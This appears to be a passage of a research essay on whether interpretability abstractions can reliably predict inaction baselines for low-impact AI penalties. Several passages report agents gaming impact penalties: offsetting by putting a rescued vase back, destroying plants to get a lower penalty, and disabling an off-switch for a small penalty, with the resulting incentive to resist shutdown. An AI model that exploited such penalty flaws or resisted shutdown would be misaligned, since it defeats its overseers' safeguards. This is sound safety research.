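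If an abstraction is valid for some inputs and not others, a researcher can try to find out which. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes replacing the single IIA score with a search for regions of the input space where the abstraction is fully faithful. The search starts with pairs of inputs for which swaps give the right result for every variable in the abstraction. In the conjunction network with an IIA of 81.25%, the input with both values false meets this criterion when paired with any of the other three inputs, but no two of those three meet it together. The largest fully faithful regions therefore contain two inputs. Someone whose data contained only "dry day, window shut" and "rainy day, window open" would measure an IIA of 100%.

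### A bound on the error at the baseline

How much can a test score reveal about a different set of states? Let P be the probability distribution of the cases in the tests, and Q the distribution of the cases for which the impact measure needs a baseline. (Q is a distribution because an agent estimates its impact many times, from many starting points.) Let e(x) be the abstraction's error in case x, between 0 and 1. Let S be the support of P, the set of all cases that P could produce. Then the average error under Q splits into two parts:

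error under Q = Σ Q(x)·e(x) over x in S + Σ Q(x)·e(x) over x outside S

Let W be the largest value of Q(x)/P(x) inside S. In the first sum, Q(x) is at most W·P(x), so that sum is at most W times the average error under P. In the second sum, e(x) is at most 1, so that sum is at most the share of Q that lies outside S. Hence

error under Q ≤ W · (error under P) + (share of Q outside S)

Suppose an abstraction errs in 1% of tests. Some situations, such as a heater that has been off for two hours, make up 1% of the data but 20% of the baseline cases, so W is 20. Another 30% of the baseline cases lie outside the support of the data. The bound on the error rate in the baseline cases is then 20 × 1% + 30% = 50%.

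The baseline error reaches that figure if all the test errors fall on the situations that are 20 times as common in the baseline as in the tests, and the abstraction is wrong everywhere outside the support. With the same test score of 99%, the baseline error is zero if the test errors all fall on cases that never occur in the baseline and the abstraction is right everywhere outside the support.

More tests help only with the first term. An abstraction that errs 0.3% of the time would pass 1,000 independent tests with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if an abstraction passes all 1,000, we can be 95% confident that its error rate under P is below about 0.3%.

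| Result of the tests | Limit on the error under P | Limit on the error under Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1% error, known exactly | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 tests, no failure | 0.3% | 36% |
| 10,000 tests, no failure | 0.03% | 30.6% |
| No error anywhere in the support | 0 | 30% |

For a single baseline state, the share outside the support is either 0% or 100%. The greenhouse's state after 20 hours of inaction is outside the support, so the bound is 100%, which sets no limit.

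An IIA also depends on which swaps one counts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measured how much this matters for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee shrank one layer from 512 units to 256 in several ways and treated each smaller network as an abstraction of the original. In each trial, every remaining unit had a fixed chance of receiving its value from a different image, and Asiaee checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer.

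| How the abstraction was made | Agreement, 10% chance of a swap | Agreement, 50% chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merging units with fitted linear maps | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Removing units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

Both columns use the same images and abstractions. Any set of swaps that can occur at 50% can also occur at 10%, so nothing here lies outside the support. But a trial that swaps all 256 units is 5²⁵⁶ (a 179-digit number) times as likely at 50% as at 10%, and a W that large makes the bound useless. The internal states of a world model also have hundreds of dimensions, so W could be enormous even where the baseline stays inside the tested region.

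Statisticians can reweight results from one distribution to estimate an average over another, and Asiaee uses this to let testers concentrate on likely failures without distorting the overall score. Reweighting works only if the tests could have sampled every case that matters for the target. Asiaee guarantees this by drawing a fixed share of the tests from the target distribution. If that share is 70%, no result gets a weight above 1/0.7, or about 1.43. To get the same guarantee for an inaction baseline, testers would need a supply of baseline states to test on.

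### What swaps do to a network's internal states

Although swaps insert only observed values, they can combine them in new ways. A swap could pair the greenhouse network's internal code for 15 °C with its code for bright sunshine, even if the two never occurred together, but no swap could insert the code for 0 °C. (The layers that run after a swap can compute values that no input produced, and Geiger and colleagues describe recursive interchange interventions that use those as sources in turn.)

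Call an internal state natural if some input produces it. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, an oral presentation at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that swapping coordinates between natural states always gives another natural state only if every combination of individually observed values is natural. Most shapes that the set of natural states could take don't meet this condition. For example, if the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc.

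Repeated swaps can produce any state in the square around the disc, but none outside it. The tests therefore cover corners that the network never reaches on its own, but not states beyond the square, where an inaction baseline may lie.

Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models. They examined three common kinds of intervention, including distributed alignment search, and all three pushed internal states further from the natural distribution than natural states lie from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid. It does raise the possibility that a test succeeds for the wrong reason, which they demonstrate with a network of three hidden units:

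u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is above zero. Each class has two natural states. To turn a class-B state into class A, the intervention adds the average class-A state minus the average class-B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), rather than making a swap.

| State | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
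|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch produces the expected output, class A, in both cases. But in the first case, the whole sum comes from u₃, which is inactive on all four natural states. When Grant and colleagues move the patched state to the nearest point between the two natural class-A states, u₃ switches off and the network no longer outputs A. A researcher who looked only at outputs would have counted the patch as evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

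A true swap can mislead in the same way. In another of their examples, a layer computes h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and the sign of the result determines the decision. On every natural input h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel and the decision depends only on h₃ and h₄. If the base is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1), swapping only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1). This changes the result from 1 to −1, which makes h₂ appear to determine the decision. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

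A patch can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context input to the three-unit network. The patched state still gives class A when the context value is below 0.75, but gives class C above that. Without the activity in u₃, the context value would have to be at least 1 to produce class C. Tests run only at context values below 0.75 would not detect this effect.

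None of the experiments involved a world model, so applying these examples to the inaction baseline requires inference. A high IIA may partly reflect pathways that the network doesn't use on real inputs, so the score may overstate how well supported the abstraction is. A world model may also contain units like u₃ that are inactive throughout the data but become active in a greenhouse at 9 °C. An abstraction can fit the data without including a variable for them.

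### Harmless divergence and a partial remedy

An intervention that leaves the natural distribution often does no damage. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adding any vector that the matrix sends to zero doesn't change the result. If a later layer uses only the sign of a quantity, changing a 2 to a 5 makes no difference, even where 5 never occurs together with the other values. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless, and reserve "pernicious" for cases that activate silent pathways or cause a change that shows up only in another context. They say that the classification depends on what the researcher wants to conclude, and that they have no general method for making it.

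*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, nevertheless turns the distinction into a rule of thumb. It flags an internal state that lies more than two standard deviations from the natural ones, after adjusting for correlations. It then labels the divergence harmless if the patch has less than 10% of the original effect and pernicious otherwise. A rule based on the size of the effect in the current context would miss the change to class C.

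As a remedy, Grant and colleagues propose training the alignment so that intervened states stay close to natural ones. After each swap, they find natural states that have the variable values the swap should have produced, average them, and penalise the distance between that average and the swapped state. On an artificial task with ten classes, training on this penalty instead of the usual objective cut the divergence along the causal dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA went from 0.997 to 0.9988. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small amount of the penalty to the usual objective also lowered the divergence without lowering IIA.

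The penalty also gave better results than the usual objective when they fitted an alignment on one cluster of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence went with higher accuracy on the unfamiliar classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in that accuracy. They tested this transfer only on small artificial tasks and warn that reducing divergence lowers the risk of silent pathways but doesn't remove it.

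The remedy makes swaps more trustworthy by keeping them near the data. To do this, it needs natural states with the right variable values to average. The data contain no such states for a greenhouse at 0 °C, so the remedy cannot be used for that inaction baseline.

### Possible failure and actual failure

The obvious reply is that showing the abstraction could fail does not establish that it does. The 50% in the worked example is the worst case, in which the abstraction is wrong every time outside the support. Errors need not follow that pattern. In the greenhouse, the cooling rule stayed correct down to five degrees below the lowest temperature in the data. The bound also treats cases outside the support as unrelated to those inside, although the same network computes both.

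Kadu and colleagues found a case where an untested difference turned out to be small. They studied a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small that picks the right name to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had measured the effects of the circuit's components one at a time, which cannot show whether one component's effect changes when another component upstream of it changes. Kadu and colleagues tested this and found that in the median run the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met their criteria for a small change in all eight sentence templates. They treat the result as exploratory because a comparison with control components was inconclusive. Extrapolating from the earlier measurements would have worked in this circuit, but they found this out by running the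 missing interventions, and their result offers no way to know it in advance.

Taking the restriction literally would also make it hard for a designer to penalise impact sensibly. If the tests give no information about the greenhouse after 20 hours, the baseline could be any number of live plants from 0 to 100. A cautious designer might then score each plan by its largest possible deviation from the baseline. For a plan that leaves a plants alive, that is the larger of a and 100 − a, so among plans that involve acting, one that kills half the plants would get the lowest penalty. Doing nothing would score zero, because its outcome is the baseline, so the agent would do nothing unless the reward for acting outweighed the penalty.

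A defender of the restriction can accept all this. An abstraction may well hold outside its tested region, but the score can't be the reason to believe so. A wrong extrapolation in ordinary interpretability research produces a wrong explanation, which a later experiment can correct, but in an impact penalty it changes what an agent does, and the agent's observations may never reveal the mistake. The defender can therefore ask for a further premise that connects tested states to untested ones. The natural candidate is that the network uses the same mechanism in both. Geiger and colleagues themselves see generalisation as central to the purpose of a computational explanation.

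## The case that a correctly identified mechanism carries over

Some researchers accept the premise that the same mechanism operates in tested and untested states. They argue that people build causal models to predict what happens when something changes, so trusting a model only in conditions already observed would give up its main advantage over a correlation. For example, someone who knows that rain comes in through an open window can predict what will happen when the robot stops working, while someone who has noticed only that the floor stays dry on days when the robot works cannot. Similarly, a neural network that has learned a compact rule rather than a table of cases should apply that rule to new inputs.

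### Explanations that predict new behaviour

Geiger and colleagues argue for a version of this view in their work on explaining minds and neural networks. They set a weak condition for implementation, under which a network implements an algorithm if some reversible recoding of its internal states makes the algorithm an abstraction of it. But they add that a claim of implementation can be true and still explain little. Researchers usually see a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it would do elsewhere, including after further training, so a good explanation has to predict unobserved behaviour.

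Their example is a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. A child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and judges whether the pairs match, meaning that both contain identical items or both contain different ones. Two diamonds match two smiling faces, and a diamond with a square matches a smile with a frown. Suppose the child succeeds, and we explain this by the same three-step algorithm as in the four-input network: compare the shapes, compare the faces, then check whether the two answers agree.

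If this explanation is right, a child who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. She only has to apply the comparison she used for the faces to the arrows, and the last step stays the same.

If she failed, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the original test had not measured the intended ability, and that her internal "same" represented at best sameness among a limited range of things. That conclusion is reasonable in psychology, but it weakens the argument as support for an impact estimate. If every failure to carry over counts as a failure to identify the mechanism, then "a correctly identified mechanism carries over" is nearly true by definition, and we find out whether we identified it correctly by trying the arrows.

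One reason to expect success in advance is compactness. If ten different objects can appear in each of the four positions, a table of all the answers needs 10⁴ = 10,000 entries. Two 100-entry tables for comparing pairs and a four-entry table for the last step need only 204 in total. A system that uses these smaller tables can answer all 10,000 questions after seeing every pair, even if it has seen few of the combinations. Handling arrows requires more, because a table of face pairs has no entry for them. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that people and neural networks both favour short descriptions, and that networks seem to start generalising at about the time algorithmic structure replaces memorised answers in their hidden layers.

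The other reason applies only if the abstraction's variables are what they call "native" to the way the system works. They give a circuit where this is doubtful. In it, D₁ records whether the first two inputs match, but it has no effect on anything because D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and the output copies D₂. We can then define a new variable B₂ that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ agree.

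| First two match | Last two match | D₁ | D₂ (the answer) | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| no | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B₂ is always 1 exactly when the last two inputs match, so after this recoding the three-step algorithm is an abstraction of the circuit. But the circuit never compares the last two inputs as a separate step. Setting "the first two match" to false requires both setting D₁ to 0 and rewriting the rule for D₂. This gives no reason to expect the right answer for arrows, since the circuit has no separate comparison to feed them into.

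*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) offers some encouraging evidence about variables that do play a causal role. These variables helped predict whether language models would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly.

### A theorem that fits any algorithm to any network

The main objection is that a high IIA may not identify a mechanism at all. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the recoding can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

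1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that produces it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
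5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. For instance, Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights meets the second condition with probability one.

The proof constructs a map from the network's internal states to a new set of coordinates. Because the inputs are countable, the map can make each coordinate identify the input on its own. Suppose we swap the coordinate for "the first two match" from a source into a base. The swapped coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base, so together they determine what the algorithm would answer. The network never produces this combination of coordinates when it runs normally, so we can choose to translate it back into an internal state from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The swap then succeeds every time, but the map carries out the algorithm's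 computation.

A perfect IIA reached this way gives no reason to trust the abstraction on other states.

### Experiments with more and more complex maps

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. They therefore tested whether such maps can be learned. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the matching task, in which each object is a list of four numbers. They then tried three kinds of map: groups of single neurons, linear maps (rotations) and reversible neural networks, which can be highly non-linear.

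Which layers appeared to implement the three-step algorithm depended on the type of map. With rotations, the algorithm scored well in the early layers and much worse in the third, but with the non-linear maps it scored close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map also reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

An algorithm that only copies the first object stayed near 50% accuracy with all three kinds of map. A non-linear map could fit it to 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but not to 1.28 million, probably because the map lacked the capacity to fit that many. Contrived maps are very hard to learn only for this algorithm, though Geiger and colleagues take the experiments to show that they are very hard to learn in general.

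The results for language models were similar. The task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and the algorithm had a single variable for the order in which the names occur. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training, while the IIA for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

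Another test by Sutter and colleagues favours the view that mechanisms carry over. In their main experiment, the same names could appear in the sentences used to fit the map and in those used to test it. When they used separate sets of names, even the complex maps failed on the untrained model, but on the trained model the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the rotation scored fairly high. Testing on new values of a familiar variable therefore distinguished a model that had learned something from one that had not. The sentences were otherwise of the same kind, so the test went only modestly beyond the data used to fit the maps.

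### Restricting the map

The usual reply to the theorem is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. A rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 adjustable numbers, far too few to give a million inputs arbitrary serial numbers. Knowing what a linear map does to 16 independent directions also tells us what it does to every other state, including those outside the data, whereas an unrestricted map fitted to the same data could do anything to other states.

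There is also a reason to expect networks to use linear codes. A layer typically begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a later layer can easily use information that a linear map can extract. Geiger and colleagues list work that has found variables this way in arithmetic, sentiment analysis, factual recall and game playing.

The best evidence for the restriction comes from networks whose algorithm is known. Let P, Q and R each be a comparison between two objects. The formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first formula and another to use the second, then tested both formulas on each. These are the approximate results once the network has computed the intermediate variables:

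| Formula the network uses | IIA of that formula, linear map | IIA of the other formula, linear map | IIA of either formula, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | 100% | 75% | close to 100% |
| Q and (P or R) | 100% | 65% | close to 100% |

Linear maps picked out the right algorithm both times, and non-linear maps could not tell the two apart.

This makes the reply plausible, but nobody has proved it. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to prefer linear maps but say they cannot justify this formally. Their rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. Some networks also don't use linear codes. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the sequence in the vector's length.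 A researcher who allowed only linear maps could miss such a variable. Geiger and colleagues know of no non-linear example in a large pretrained language model, but they expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the system and the task.

Linear maps can also find mechanisms that aren't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model in which an internal direction controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". They add a neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, but don't connect it to anything later in the model.

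For illustration, a sentence about one man might have the state (−1, −0.5) and a sentence about one woman (1, −0.5), where the first number is the gender neuron and the second is the verb direction. Both give "is". A linear map can re-express each state as the sum and difference of its two numbers. Swapping the woman's sum into the man's state makes the sum 0.5 and leaves the difference at −0.5, so the state becomes (0, 0.5) and the verb becomes "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the gender neuron affects nothing in the model.

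*Parasite Features* proves that such linear maps exist whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output strongly enough, even if the model never connects the two. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

The problem also arose with an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. To add 27 and 64, a model might use a variable for the carried 1. If so, replacing that variable's value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. Yet when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two coordinates that the map relied on, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model adds without them,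 though not proof, because models can compensate for missing parts. The geometry also supported this conclusion. The direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer, whereas the two lined up in a genuine case involving verb agreement.

A false link of this kind matters for an inaction baseline because it operates only during swaps. An ordinary rollout has no swaps, so the abstraction would predict an effect that the network doesn't produce. A high IIA, even with a linear map, is therefore not enough to argue that a mechanism carries over. It would help to show that the network depends on the variable and that the alignment holds for new values.

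### New values and new mechanisms

Suppose the abstraction correctly describes how the network computes its predictions. Whether it can then support impact estimates against an inaction baseline depends on how the world in which the agent does nothing differs from the observed data.

In the matching task, the arrows are new values of old variables, and the steps that follow are the same as before. The living room can change in this way too. Suppose the data include a few brief showers that wet the floor before the robot shut the window, and in the idle rollout it rains for an hour. The data already include rain coming through an open window, and only the amount is new, so it's reasonable to predict a wetter floor. The prediction could still be wrong, since a network can follow a rule closely within the range of its data but not outside it.

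But suppose that after forty minutes the water reaches an extension lead under the sofa, trips the circuit breaker and switches off the freezer. If nothing like this happened in the data, it is a new mechanism, like the keeper's backup heater in the greenhouse. Geiger and colleagues' argument does not extend to such cases, and a network trained only on this room can't be relied on to predict them.

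Two houses could behave identically in every state the data cover, even though only one has the extension lead. Both would produce the same data with the same probability, so the same training procedure would be equally likely to produce any given network from either. Any prediction such a network makes about the freezer in the idle room will be wrong for at least one of the houses, and a faithful abstraction of the network will reproduce the mistake, as in the greenhouse example.

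Some theorems show that certain kinds of successful behaviour guarantee a matching internal structure, but a system that has only dealt with a tended room may not have shown that behaviour.

It is also not always clear in advance which kind of change a designer faces. A temperature of 10 °C is another value of a familiar variable, but it is also the point at which the keeper steps in. In the matching task, the experimenter can determine the right answer for arrows because the definition of "same" covers them, but no definition determines what happens in an idle house. To rely on the mechanism there, a designer needs to know from a source other than the abstraction that nothing new starts between the observed states and the baseline. That is much easier to establish for a minute of inaction than for a week.

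## The case for baselines close to observed states

A third answer to the mismatch is to choose a baseline that the model can predict reliably. For example, a designer who can't rule out surprises in a week of inaction can use a baseline of one hour instead. The baselines in the literature differ widely in how easy they are to predict. The table lists what each one requires after an agent has heated the greenhouse for 20 hours.

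| Baseline | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|
| Starting state | nothing, since the agent observed it |
| Stepwise inaction | the latest hour without heating |
| Inaction | all 20 hours without heating |
| Agent never switched on | all 20 hours, including what people do in the agent's absence |

Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise between the stepwise and inaction baselines, in which the agent compares its plan with a limited period of inaction starting from its current state. An idle greenhouse at 20 °C stays within the range of the data for five hours, so a five-hour window would suit it.

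### A world in which nobody switches the agent on

The baseline in the last row comes from *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017). Armstrong and Levinstein make the agent's absence a real possibility by imagining that the signal to switch it on travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The agent compares the world given that the signal arrives ("on") with the world given that it doesn't ("off").

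In one version of their penalty, R, designers describe the world with millions or billions of coarse variables. If v is one possible combination of their values, then

R = maxᵥ | P(v given on) − P(v given off) |

Armstrong and Levinstein use probabilities because almost any act changes the future in ways nobody can foresee. Suppose the agent makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then decides a close election. The outcome depends on the breakfast, but nobody could have predicted how. The chances of each result are therefore about the same with the agent on or off, so the penalty is small.

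The agent calculates R from its own estimates, so a confident mistake about the "off" world does the same damage as before. Suppose the number of live plants is the only variable. If the model assigns probability 1 to the plants dying without the agent, clearing the beds (plan X) gets a penalty of 0 and heating as usual (plan Y) gets 1, the reverse of the correct values. If the model instead gives the plants an even chance of survival, both plans get 0.5, so the penalty no longer wrongly favors clearing the beds, but it doesn't help the agent choose between the plans.

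This baseline also differs from one in which the agent is present but idle. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect that people who found the signal blocked would probably try again. But there may be data on a world without the agent. A greenhouse could have years of records from before anyone installed the heating agent, and these might show the keeper's heater running.

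### Why designers did not choose the nearest baseline

The starting state is the easiest baseline to predict, but using it can lead an agent to prevent changes it would not have caused. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) showed this in a small gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the sushi away, because eating it would put many states out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. With the inaction and stepwise baselines, the agents left the sushi alone, because the person also eats it in the baseline.

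The inaction baseline led to offsetting, as with the rescued vase. An agent that has saved the vase is penalized at every later step while the vase stays whole, and it can end the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt. This did not happen when Krakovna and colleagues used relative reachability without discounting and counted only losses of reachability. The agent could always put the vase back, so taking it off the belt incurred no penalty and there was nothing to offset.

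Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency* (2019) to prevent offsetting. The agent is penalized once, when it takes the vase off the belt, and not for leaving the vase alone afterwards. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, every penalty with this baseline avoided both interference and offsetting. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it, on the grounds that the agent is penalized only once for each effect and never for inaction.

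The stepwise baseline is also the easiest to predict after the starting state, but it loses much of this advantage once designers add inaction rollouts to catch delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues replace the value V of a state s, such as how easily the agent can reach some other state from it, with an average over the rollout:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · V(sₖ)

where sₖ is the state after k idle steps from s, the sum runs over all k from 0 upwards, and γ is a discount factor below 1. States at least n steps away carry a total weight of γⁿ. If γ is 0.99, for example, 37% of the weight falls on states at least 100 idle steps away. The baseline state is one step from the data, but the penalty depends on predictions that run much further.

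Even rollouts miss some delayed effects. In their later work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for opening the door. Once the agent is outside, though, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. With the inaction baseline, the door never opens and the vase survives, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the inaction policy from the start. They recommend it because of the incentives it gives the agent, but it produces a baseline that is much harder to predict.

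They accept that this brings offsetting back, and suggest preventing the harmful kind by rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, such as every state with an intact vase. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent may then pursue those states despite their side effects, and that it gains a reason to resist shutdown because it keeps receiving reward after finishing the task. Many tasks also have no finished state to reward.

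They would prefer a new baseline that lets the agent close the door but not return the vase to the belt. They suggest that a causal graph of the environment, if one is available, could identify the consequences of completing the task, so that the agent would be free to undo only its other effects. An interpretable abstraction could supply such a graph. It would then be used to determine which variables affect which, rather than to predict the number of live plants after 20 idle hours.

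### Short and long comparisons in the greenhouse

Suppose the greenhouse is at 20 °C and clearing the beds takes an hour. If the agent skips that action, the temperature falls to 19 °C and all 100 plants live. The data include many hours without heating, so this prediction is well supported. Clearing the beds gets a deviation of 100, which is correct.

If we add 20-hour rollouts, we average the deviation over hours 1 to 20. After the agent clears the beds, there are no live plants at any hour. In the baseline rollout, the temperature reaches 5 °C at hour 15, so the abstraction predicts 100 live plants for the first 15 hours and none for the last five. The average deviation is therefore 75. It should be 100, because the keeper's heater would have kept the plants alive.

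The estimated impact of an hour of heating is no longer zero either. Heating keeps the greenhouse at 20 °C for that hour, so in the idle rollout that follows, the plants die one hour later than in the baseline. The plant counts differ by 100 for one hour in 20, or by 5 on average.

| Comparison with the stepwise baseline | Clearing the beds | One hour of heating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value in every row | 100 | 0 |
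| After one hour | 100 | 0 |
| Average over five hours | 100 | 0 |
| Average over 20 hours | 75 | 5 |
| At hour 20 only | 0 | 0 |

The 20-hour average still ranks the two actions correctly, but the agent incurs the penalty at every step. After 16 hours of normal heating, its penalties total 80, while those of an agent that cleared the beds in the first hour and then did nothing total only 75. Clearing the beds therefore ends up with the lower total penalty, as it did with the inaction baseline.

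Short rollouts keep the abstraction close to tested states, but they miss slow harms. Suppose the agent shuts an irrigation valve and the plants take 30 hours to wilt. With a five-hour rollout, this would count as harmless. A rollout long enough to include the wilting reaches temperatures at which nobody has tested the abstraction, and there it wrongly predicts that the plants would die of cold even if the agent did nothing. No length of inaction rollout avoids both problems.

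### Attainable utility preservation

The method in *Conservative Agency*, attainable utility preservation, applies the attainable utility deviation to single actions. With a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Here ∅ is the null action, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Turner and colleagues usually divide this sum by the total of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over the auxiliary goals, so the scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter.

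The two sides of the comparison differ by one action, but each Q-value depends on everything that follows under the best policy for an auxiliary goal, which the agent may never have followed. The goal determines whether this takes the model outside the tested region. Suppose one auxiliary goal in the greenhouse is to grow tomatoes. The best policy after an idle hour is to turn the heating back on, which keeps the temperature in the familiar range. The model can correctly predict a good harvest after the null action and none after clearing the beds, so clearing the beds gets a large penalty.

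Suppose another goal gives a reward of 1 for cooling the greenhouse to 5 °C, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per hour. According to the abstraction, this takes 15 hours if the agent starts by doing nothing and 16 if it heats for an hour first. The values are 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.206 and 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.185, so heating gets a penalty of about 0.02. But the keeper actually steps in at 10 °C, so the goal is unattainable and the penalty should be zero.

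Comparing an action with a single null action can also miss a delayed effect. In one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within the first two steps. Take an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996, as in their experiments. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the best policy for staying on then disables the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although disabling the switch lets the agent run indefinitely instead of shutting down. Turner and colleagues solve this with rollouts in which the agent keeps doing nothing up to step nine. These rollouts include the shutdown but require predicting further ahead.

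In *Conservative Agency*, the planning agents had perfect models of the environment for their rollouts, but took their auxiliary Q-values from a separate agent that had learned them by trial and error. The full method passed all five tests, including those for interference and offsetting. The agent that used learned values without rollouts passed four and failed the off-switch test. It had explored at random for 4,000 episodes on boards of a few squares, so it had probably seen most of the states that mattered, and these tests therefore provide little evidence about unfamiliar states.

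Turner and colleagues later tested a learned value function in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states, without using a simulator for the penalty. They trained the value function for a million steps, then froze it while the agent learned its task. The penalty compared each action with a single null action. But to measure side effects, they compared the final pattern of cells with the pattern that would have developed without the agent, which they could calculate because SafeLife is a game.

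Side effects fell to 39% on one task and to 28%, 63% and about 75% on the other three. This is encouraging for short comparisons, since a penalty based on one null action reduced damage as measured against a full inaction baseline. But three of the four tasks had no random changes, and in the main comparison the agents faced the same environments they had trained in, so an error like the one about the keeper had little chance to appear.

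Krakovna and colleagues tried another approach in their experiments with future tasks. The agent estimated the inaction baseline from its own experience of the null action, and assumed that nothing would change in any state where it had never tried that action. On their gridworlds this worked about as well as an exact model. In the greenhouse, the same rule would predict that the temperature falls to 15 °C, the edge of the data, and stays there. It would therefore predict 100 surviving plants, which is the correct number for 15 °C, but without a keeper the plants would actually die.

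*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight of a similar penalty after each observed loss. This adjustment bounds the long-run rate of those losses but not the error in the baseline.

### What a short comparison needs from the data

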